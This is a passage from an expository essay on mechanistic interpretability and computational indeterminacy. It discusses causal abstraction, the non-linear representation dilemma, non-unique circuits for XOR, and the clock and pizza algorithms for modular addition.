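| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the same voltages, the device is an AND gate if the middle band counts as 0, since the output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate if the middle band counts as 1, since the output is then 1 when at least one input is 1.

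Suppose the inputs come from gauges on two water tanks, with low for empty, middle for partly full and high for full. Two people could read the same output at the same moment and use the device as different gates. Someone checking whether both tanks are full can count "partly full" as "not full" and use it as an AND gate, while someone checking whether either tank has any water can count "partly full" as "not empty" and use it as an OR gate.

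Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call it "computational indeterminacy" when one physical system could be computing any of several functions and no fact determines which. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, distinguishes between implementing a function and computing it. The device implements both gates as a matter of physical fact, but which one it computes in a given context depends on what its states carry information about. If low and middle voltages both mean that a tank is "not full", the device computes AND. It would still compute AND if the tanks were batteries and those voltages both meant "not charged", because only the grouping of the voltages matters.

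Other philosophers have tried to settle the matter without appealing to content. Joe Dewhurst holds that the device's computation is just its pattern of voltages, and that "AND" and "OR" are interpretations people add. This removes the choice between them, but it also means that an electrical AND gate doesn't compute the same function as a hydraulic one, or as an electrical one that runs at different voltages. Similarly, no two networks with different internal values could share an algorithm, which is a serious drawback for interpretability researchers.

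Gualtiero Piccinini looks instead at what the device is connected to. If its output goes to a pump that starts only at a high voltage, low and middle voltages have the same effect, which is a reason to group them together. Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the same indeterminacy can arise for the whole system, including its connections.

That essay uses a simpler gate with two voltages, whose output is high if either input is high. It is an OR gate if high counts as 1, and an AND gate if low counts as 1, because the output is low only when both inputs are low. Shagrir imagines the gate inside a robot arm with a touch sensor on each side. In one arm, touch sends a high voltage, and the arm moves if either side is touched. In another, touch sends a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both sides are touched. We would explain the first arm's movement by OR and the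 second's by AND, though the gate is the same, and Shagrir attributes this difference to what the voltages represent.

Frances Egan, whose theory of computation Shagrir was criticizing, replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts are enough. The sensors send different voltages in the two arms, and the gate responds to each voltage according to its physical organization. In Egan's view, describing what the voltages represent is a "gloss" on these facts and explains nothing further.

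Egan seems right that the wiring explains how each arm moves, but the wiring doesn't settle which function to name. An arm that moves if either side is touched also stays still only if neither side is touched. Its behavior is OR if touching and moving count as 1, and AND if not touching and staying still count as 1. Someone has to choose what counts as 1 to prefer either description.

A language model's vocabulary determines how to read its inputs and outputs. The token "Mary" is the same token whatever anyone thinks the model is doing. The model's internal values have no such labels, so researchers looking for an algorithm inside a network have to decide which values count as the same.

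### Triviality arguments

If people may group physical states however they like, a device could compute far more than two functions. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any object runs almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states in four seconds. If we label the first and third states "A" and the other two "B", the rock has gone through the states of a program that alternates between A and B, in the right order. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its molecules had the same structure as the program.

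David Chalmers replied that a definition of implementation should require more. The labels on the rock describe only what it happened to do, whereas a computer running a program would still have followed the program if its state had been different. Chalmers also required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object. If a program has two memory cells, the object needs two parts, and changing one must affect the other as the program prescribes.

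*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this idea using causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm under a fixed translation.

### How causal abstraction works

The standard example is a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. It presents two pairs of objects, (a, b) and (c, d), and asks whether the relation within one pair, same or different, is also the relation within the other. The correct answer is the truth value of

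(a = b) = (c = d)

The answer is "yes" for two circles followed by two squares, since both pairs match, and for a circle and a square followed by a square and a circle, since neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, B₁ (true if a = b) and B₂ (true if c = d), and answers "yes" if they have the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network for this task. With 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, its first layer has four units:

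max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), max(0, c − d), max(0, d − c)

The first two add up to p = |a − b|, which is 0 if a and b match and 1 if they don't. The last two add up to q = |c − d|. The later layers combine these into

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

and an output of 0 means "yes". If both pairs match, p and q are 0 and so is y. If neither matches, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, so y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y is 0.01, which means "no".

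The network gives the right answers, but so would a table. To test whether it also follows the algorithm, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an alignment. B₁ corresponds to the first pair of units and is true when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to the other pair in the same way.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as two circles and two squares (0, 0, 1, 1). B₁ and B₂ are both true, and the answer is "yes".
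3. Run it on a source input, such as (0, 1, 1, 1), and note the values of the units for B₁. They are 0 and 1, so B₁ is false.
4. Run the base input again with those two values in place of the originals. Now p is 1, q is 0 and y is 0.01, so the network answers "no".
5. Make the same change in the algorithm. With B₁ false and B₂ true, it also answers "no".

Step 4 is patching, or an interchange intervention. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree for every intervention that the researcher allows:

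τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, the low-level system, and H is the high-level algorithm. L_i is the network after intervention i, ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. So changing the network, running it and translating the output must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

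Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, worked through a larger version with three shapes, which has 81 possible inputs. Changing either variable alone gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and changing both at once gives 531,441. Their hand-built network matched the algorithm in every case. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and this figure equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

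Trained networks also tend to spread each variable over many units. Suppose one unit holds B₁ + B₂ and another holds B₁ − B₂, where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. Changing either unit alone changes both variables. Half the sum of the two units is B₁, and half their difference is B₂, so a researcher can convert to these coordinates, change B₁ alone and convert back. If both variables start as true, the units hold 2 and 0, and making B₁ false changes them to 1 and −1.

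This conversion is an alignment map. It has to be reversible, and here it is also linear, because it only adds fixed multiples of the units' values. Distributed alignment search finds such maps by training a map's parameters until the patched network gives the outputs that the algorithm would give. On the same-or-different task, researchers failed to match a trained network's individual units to B₁ and B₂, but succeeded after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

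### A theorem that makes every algorithm fit

Nothing in the definition requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Sentences do.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so its values never coincide for two of them.
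- For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's values would make the network give that answer.
- The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and a spare unit in every layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers use in practice, which set variables to values they take on actual inputs or as a result of earlier interventions of this sort.

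The proof relies on each layer's values identifying the input. An unrestricted map can rewrite those values so that each coordinate identifies the input by itself. For example, a network for the same-or-different task might keep its 16 possible inputs distinct. If the inputs are numbered from 1 to 16 in binary order, two circles and two squares, (0, 0, 1, 1), is input 4, and (0, 1, 1, 1) is input 8. On input 4, the map gives the coordinates (4, 4, 4), where the first stands for B₁, the second stands for B₂, and the third is spare.

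Patching B₁ from input 8 changes the coordinates to (8, 4, 4), a mixture that no ordinary input produces. The network's normal behaviour therefore doesn't constrain how the map converts this mixture back into unit values. B₁ is false for input 8 and B₂ is true for input 4, so the algorithm would answer "no". The proof has the map convert (8, 4, 4) into unit values from which the later layers answer "no", and the third condition guarantees that such values exist. The proof does the same for every other mixture. There are enough suitable sets of unit values to give each mixture a different one, so the map remains reversible.

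The map therefore already contains the algorithm's answers, like a lookup table, and the later layers only have to output them. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this as "a form of extreme overfitting".

The second condition is crucial because it rules out some algorithms for networks that discard information. The hand-built network from the previous example doesn't satisfy it, because its first layer has the same values for two circles as for two squares. No map could recover from that layer which shape a was, so an algorithm that copies a and compares it later doesn't fit. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random starting weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, if their values are exact real numbers. They also found no two inputs that produced the same values in the small trained networks they checked.

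Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments. Chalmers had hoped that causal and structural requirements would rule out trivial implementations, but these maps satisfy both.

### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three types of map: one that picks out individual units, a linear one, and a non-linear one made from a reversible neural network. They tested the maps on held-out data.

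A network with three layers of 16 units got over 99% of answers right on the same-or-different task. With linear maps, the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which could suggest that the variables are in the early layers. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, so the match no longer indicated where the variables are. The match was still above 80% when the network's weights were random.

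The maps failed for one algorithm, which stores a copy of *a* and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. Further tests suggested that the network did preserve *a*, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited size of their maps.

In a more telling experiment, they knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to use that one. The task was to compute

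((a = b) and (c = d)) or ((c = d) and (e = f))

which is logically equivalent to

(c = d) and ((a = b) or (e = f))

The two formulas suggest two algorithms with different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to hold the first formula's variables in its second layer. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored almost perfectly in that layer, and the second scored about 75%. When they trained a network on the second formula, the first algorithm scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, so the test could no longer detect which algorithm each network had been trained to implement.

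The language model experiments tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. A typical prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or second name starts the second sentence, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for models of every size before any training, when their weights were random.

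The fifth condition of the theorem excludes these untrained models, since they can't do the task. The algorithm also can't be a true causal abstraction of them, because when the base and source are the same sentence, the map and its inverse cancel out and the model gives its own answer, which is often wrong. A score of 100% is possible only because the tests combine different sentences, which lets the map supply the answers.

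In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. A complex non-linear map was nearly perfectly accurate throughout training, even long before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another. The non-linear maps now failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100% on the trained one, where linear maps also did reasonably well. So the perfect scores on random weights probably depended on the maps learning particular names.

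The researchers face what they call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they assume that networks encode information linearly, which is part of what they want to find out, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing from the test. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained language model. However, they cited small recurrent networks that store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. No linear map can separate the two, so researchers who used only linear maps would miss such variables.

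### Whether new cases can select the algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are even inclined to say that a causal abstraction under any reversible map is enough for a network to implement an algorithm. They hold that a causal explanation should identify what would have happened if things had been different, and how to control the outcome. The map meets this standard because it identifies which internal values to change to make a network respond as if two shapes were the same, though the changes may be too complicated for anyone to carry out.

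They admit that some cases still look wrong. One such circuit has two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is true if a = b. D₂ is the answer to the whole task, which the circuit works out from all four objects at once, and the output copies D₂. The circuit has no separate variable for whether c = d. But D₁ and D₂ have the same value exactly when c = d, so a reversible map can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂" and recover the usual algorithm. To set B₁ to true in this circuit, a researcher has to fix D₁ as true and rewrite D₂ so that it compares only c and d. Many people would deny that the circuit follows the algorithm.

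Geiger, Harding and Icard doubt that anyone could reasonably ask for more than the permissive definition gives if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But most tasks are open-ended. If a child can do the task with shapes and faces, we expect the child to manage it with arrows that point up or down, because we think the child compares the two relations. If the child failed with arrows, we would conclude that the child's representation of "same" covered only some kinds of sameness. A good mapping therefore has to predict new cases, and one that doesn't reflect how the system works probably won't. This gives linear maps some support, and variables that researchers found with them have helped to predict language models' answers to new kinds of question.

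The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a related difficulty with a model that has two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. Under the post's formal definition, an abstraction that treats the other input as the cause is still valid, even though it makes wrong predictions when the inputs differ. A commenter proposed adding to the explanation the condition that the inputs are equal. The poster replied that this would fix the predictions, but the explanation would still be wrong about the cause.

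Requiring an algorithm to predict the network's outputs on new cases means specifying part of the task. Someone has to decide which new cases matter, and whether a red arrow and a blue arrow count as the same if both point up, because nothing inside the network determines this. But a prediction can be tested without a standard of correctness. An algorithm that never carries predicts 28 for 19 + 19, and the prediction succeeds if the network outputs 28. So researchers can choose between algorithms once they have a range of inputs and a way to read them. The theorem doesn't need an outside standard either. Its fifth condition refers to correct outputs, but the proof also works if "correct" means whatever the network outputs.

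Prediction is also limited, because the two formulas with six objects agree on every possible input. Correct answers to new questions therefore can't favour one formula over the other, but mistakes might. A network that computes c = d once and gets it wrong should fail wherever that comparison matters, while one that computes it separately for each half of the longer formula could fail in only one half.

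### When two explanations are equivalent

Méloux and colleagues had found rival algorithms for the same small networks, and a single algorithm can also run on many networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) therefore compares families of networks. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, at least approximately.

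The exact definition starts with a chosen class of allowed alignment maps, Π. The implementations of an explanation A are all the versions of a network that A describes accurately under some map in Π. The distance between two explanations, d(A₁, A₂), is the Hausdorff distance between their sets of implementations, which is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. The explanations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen threshold.

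Whether two explanations count as equivalent depends on Π, the set of allowed maps. If Π contains only one map and the explanation is the network itself, that explanation has a single implementation, and any equivalent explanation must have exactly the same one. If Π includes every map, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that very different explanations have the same implementations, so nearly all of them become equivalent. Researchers therefore can't use the account to decide which maps to allow.

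Sun and Toneva proved that similarity between two networks' internal values puts limits on the distance between their explanations. Let r be the error that remains after fitting linear maps from each network's values to the other's. Let s be an allowance for differences in the networks' outputs and for how far each layer is from being a linear translation of its output. Then

d(A₁, A₂) ≥ (r − s) / (k + 1)

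where k measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the internal values. If r is 0.9, s is 0.3 and k is 2, the explanations are at least 0.2 apart. There is also an upper limit:

d(A₁, A₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + r + s

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same explanation, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the internal values. A permissive class of maps makes κ₁ and κ₂ large, so even very similar internal values reveal little about the explanations.

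Sun and Toneva estimate whether two networks have equivalent explanations without knowing either explanation. They alter parts of one network that don't matter for its behaviour, which gives a variant with the same explanation. Then they check whether the original network's internal values are closer to those of the variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an explanation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. A score called congruity is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer. If the variant is closer in 150 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.5.

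They first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count, and they turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished the programs. Congruity was high between networks with the same program and averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

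Earlier studies of indirect object identification had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a much larger one.

They define a task as a set of inputs, without stating which outputs are correct, so two networks that make the same mistakes for the same reasons could have equivalent explanations. But their method requires knowing which components matter. For the language models, they made variants by altering components outside the circuits that earlier studies identified, so any errors in identifying those circuits could affect the scores.

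## Experiments on small networks that can be fully examined

Sutter and colleagues' theorem relies on alignment maps so flexible that they can supply the answers themselves. But one network can have many explanations even when researchers choose from a finite list. Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule specifies the task completely, because it gives the output for all four possible input pairs. The networks were small enough for the researchers to test every candidate explanation of the types they considered.

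### Two formulas for XOR

One formula for XOR is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Let P and Q be the intermediate steps of the one, and R and S those of the other:

| A | B | P: A or B | Q: A and B | P and not Q | R: A and not B | S: B and not A | R or S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
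| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps are different. P and Q have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), while the values of R and S differ between these inputs.

A network can use both formulas at once. Consider one with four hidden units,

p = a + b, q = max(0, a + b − 1), r = max(0, a − b), s = max(0, b − a)

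and the output y = p − 2q + r + s, where 0.5 or more counts as 1. On the four inputs, in the order of the table, y is 0, 2, 2 and 0, so the network computes XOR. If a researcher sets r and s to zero, y becomes 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the answers are still right. Setting p and q to zero instead gives the same result. The units p and q follow the P–Q formula and the units r and s follow the R–S formula, and each pair is a perfect circuit.

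Six of the 16 subsets of the units p, q, r and s give the right answer on every input: p and q, r and s, all four, and every set of three except p, r and s. Two of these circuits tie for smallest, so choosing by size doesn't identify a single circuit.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this "overdetermination", meaning that several separate pathways could each produce the behaviour alone. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

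### Searching for the circuit first or the algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. The circuit-first approach, which they call "where-then-what", has two steps:

1. List the possible subsets of the network and keep those that reproduce its behaviour by themselves.
2. For each of these circuits, look for ways to translate its internal values into the steps of a logical formula. Keep the translations that match the formula's steps consistently.

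The number of subsets of connections grows quickly with the size of the network. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output has 18 connections, and therefore 262,144 possible subsets.

In the example network that Méloux and colleagues describe in most detail, 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, which gives about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

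One circuit can have so many interpretations because researchers choose which values count as true. The unit p above has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs, so it can be an OR gate or an AND gate depending on whether 1 counts as true, like Shagrir's device with three voltage bands. Researchers make the same choice for every unit, and many combinations of choices produce a consistent formula, though many others don't.

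The algorithm-first approach, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places where it might run, testing each by interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the example network and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect accuracy, so both the algorithm and its location were ambiguous.

These approaches can give different results for the same network. In the four-unit network, p and q are a perfect circuit for the P–Q formula. Suppose a researcher runs the network on (1, 0) and replaces p with its value on (0, 0), which is 0. P and Q are now both false, so the formula gives 0, but the network still outputs 1 because r hasn't changed. The interchange test therefore rejects an explanation that the circuit test accepts. Even this stricter test left 159 mappings in the trained network.

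### What the counts show

Larger networks had more explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but didn't make the explanation unique. Changing the length of training or adding noise didn't make it unique either. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour of one part of a larger network that classified digits.

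These results support the view that a task can be specified independently of mechanism. Anyone can check whether a network computes XOR by looking at its output for each of the four inputs, without knowing which of the 85 circuits is the "real" one. But a complete specification doesn't determine the mechanism, even when researchers can examine every part of the network. They can't attribute this to ambiguity in the task, as they might for a task like identifying indirect objects.

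However, the counts don't show that the network computes XOR in 85 different ways, because they include variants of the same mechanism along with different mechanisms like the P–Q and R–S pairs. For example, suppose a network uses only r and s, but also has two units that don't affect the output. All four subsets that contain both r and s are perfect circuits, although the network uses only one mechanism.

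*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop study, examined when equivalent circuits arise by training small networks on logical functions while varying their design and training. Networks with larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections or to keep its units' roles separate correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

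Task complexity was a strong predictor. When the researchers simplified the task, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits. So a network can have a single working mechanism and still have many circuits that pass the usual test. This may help explain why Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several gates.

Researchers can't infer from experiments on four-input functions how many mechanisms a language model has for a task. They can't list all of a large model's circuits, and most of its tasks have no complete list of inputs. A large model has far more room for redundant pathways, but it must use that room for far more tasks. There is some direct evidence from language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families,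 and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits in large language models that perform well on the same task but share few parts.

### Accepting several explanations or testing harder

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop expecting a unique explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of several good explanations they have. But Méloux and colleagues consider the lack of a unique explanation a problem if the aim is to understand the network. They also say a unique explanation may be unattainable without further constraints, since some sciences have several valid theories of the same thing.

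*The Dead Salmons* develops the practical option by treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions about a network, such as how changing a particular unit would affect the output. Researchers have to state the questions, the kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. They should also run the same method on comparison networks, such as copies with random weights, because exhaustive searches have found explanations even for random networks.

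Asking what happens when units are removed can determine which explanation of the four-unit network is best. Both pairs of units explain which inputs give 1. However, removing r lowers y on (1, 0) from 2 to 1, while an explanation that mentions only p and q predicts no change. Similar questions about the other units rule out every circuit except the full set of four, so the best explanation is that the network uses both formulas. *The Dead Salmons* recommends such targeted interventions for overdetermination, whereas restricting the allowed explanations works better when many models fit the same data.

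The other option that Méloux and colleagues propose is to tighten the criteria. The forum post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* tried this on a small XOR network. It compares a "clean" run of the network with a "corrupted" run on a different input, and swaps values between them in four ways:

| Test | Swap | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Put the circuit's clean values into the corrupted run | The clean output returns |
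| Necessity | Put the circuit's corrupted values into the clean run | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Put the clean values of everything outside the circuit into the corrupted run | The clean output doesn't return |
| Independence | Put the corrupted values of everything outside the circuit into the clean run | The clean output remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only one set of neurons had the highest score on both completeness and independence, so the helpful tests were those that changed the rest of the network. But these neurons could be connected in several ways, all with the same scores. In this one example at least, stricter tests reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it.

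### The clock and the pizza

The rival mechanisms discussed so far were inside one network. Researchers have also compared separately trained networks, using a task related to XOR. XOR is addition modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, and these networks were trained on addition with larger moduli.

In modular addition, the task is to output the remainder when a + b is divided by n, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. On a clock face, for example, n is 12 and 11 + 3 = 2. This specification is also complete. When n is 59, a common choice in this research, there are 3,481 possible inputs.

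Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solved this task by treating numbers as angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the "clock" and describes another, the "pizza". Both methods begin by placing each number t on a circle, at the point (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 360°k/n. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets the angle between consecutive numbers. With n = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° from the next, as on an ordinary clock.

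The clock method adds the two angles. For 11 and 3, the angles are u = 330° and v = 90°, and the network can use the identities

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v = 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v = −0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

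which is 1 for the answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoint's coordinates are

½(cos u + cos v) = cos((u − v)/2) cos((u + v)/2)

½(sin u + sin v) = cos((u − v)/2) sin((u + v)/2)

For 11 and 3, the midpoint is (0.43, 0.25), which is at 30°, half the angle of the right answer. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, but some are on the opposite side, at 210°. Doubling the angle gives the right answer for these too, because 2 × 210° = 420°, which is the same position as 60°.

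To double the angle, the network can use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and a similar one for the sine. At t = 30°, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.5, so the approximation is rough. But it turns the midpoint (0.43, 0.25) into (0.18, 0.35), which is at about 63°, and 2 is still the nearest answer.

The pizza's score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

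This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The factor equals the midpoint's distance from the centre:

| Inputs that add up to 2 modulo 12 | Midpoint | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | (0.75, 0.43) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 and 3 | (0.43, 0.25) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 9 | (−0.43, −0.25) | 1 | 0.50 |
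| 4 and 10 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails for 4 and 10 because they are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The numbers 1 and 7 have the same midpoint but a different sum, so the method can't tell the two sums apart. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but the score is weak for pairs that are nearly opposite.

Networks handle pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle by using several circles with different frequencies, since those pairs usually aren't opposite on the other circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

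The researchers identified each network's method partly from how its score for the correct answer varied. A measure they call distance irrelevance is 0 if this score depends only on the difference between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Another measure compares how small changes to each input's point on the circle affect the scores. The effects were 99% similar in the pizza network and 33% similar in the clock network. When the researchers isolated one of the pizza network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

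The two networks were trained on the same task, but the clock network learned its own attention weights, while the pizza network had fixed, uniform ones. The clock algorithm has to multiply values from different inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can compute because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of learned and uniform attention. As the share of learned attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

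Some networks seemed to combine both methods, and many used neither. Among one-layer transformers that got every validation example right, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles clearly enough to meet the researchers' criterion.

### Whether the clock and the pizza are one mechanism

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you replace a calculation modulo 12 with easier ones modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, to find 11 + 3 modulo 12, you can first work out that the sum has remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also has remainder 2 when divided by 4, which leaves 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2 because it is the only number in both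 lists.

A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split in this way, but networks can do something similar with waves. Each neuron has a frequency and is active for a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for that frequency. These sets take the place of the exact lists. Adding up m frequencies, f₁ to f_m, gives a possible answer c the score

h(c) = Σ cos(2πfᵢ(c − a − b)/n)

The right answer scores the maximum of 1 at every frequency, whereas a wrong answer may score high at one frequency but usually scores low at others.

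McCracken and colleagues proved that a few random frequencies are usually enough. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For example, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900.

The number of frequencies in trained clock and pizza networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In most of the settings tested, the researchers could replace a network's neurons with fitted waves without reducing its accuracy. The abstract algorithm could have failed these tests, so it is more than a label that would fit any network. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the numbers are an exception, because they use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59) instead of a handful.

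McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. On their account, the clock and the pizza could be different circuits that implement the same algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are equivalent and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally.

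Their argument begins with the inputs to the first layer's neurons, each of which is approximately

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If φ = ψ for every neuron, these values depend on a and b only through the sum of their points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The values then form a flat disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the neurons keep the two angles separate, and the values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under the theorem's assumptions, neither case produces the clock's circle of summed angles at this stage.

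Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the original clock and pizza models published by Zhong and colleagues. For the neurons of one frequency, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in both models, as expected for a disc. The researchers also trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In both transformer designs, the neurons usually responded most strongly when a and b were about equal, which suggests that φ and ψ were similar. A simpler network that received the two numbers' encodings side by side formed a torus instead. Because a disc is a projection of a torus, the researchers think even this network uses the same general method.

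The two transformer designs weren't identical. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contained a wave that depended on a + b, as if attention were doing a little of the clock's multiplication. Zhong and colleagues' measures showed a difference between the designs, though they couldn't classify every network correctly. On a scale where 0 means that two distributions are the same, the designs were 0.78 apart in how similarly their two inputs affected the scores, while the two most different designs were 1.35 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues emphasize how close the transformers are, but they label this gap a "very strong difference" in their statistical tests.

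The number of mechanisms therefore depends on the level of description:

| What the researcher compares | Pizza-style and clock-style transformers |
|---|---|
| Correct outputs | The same |
| Abstract algorithm | The same: combine several frequencies to single out one answer |
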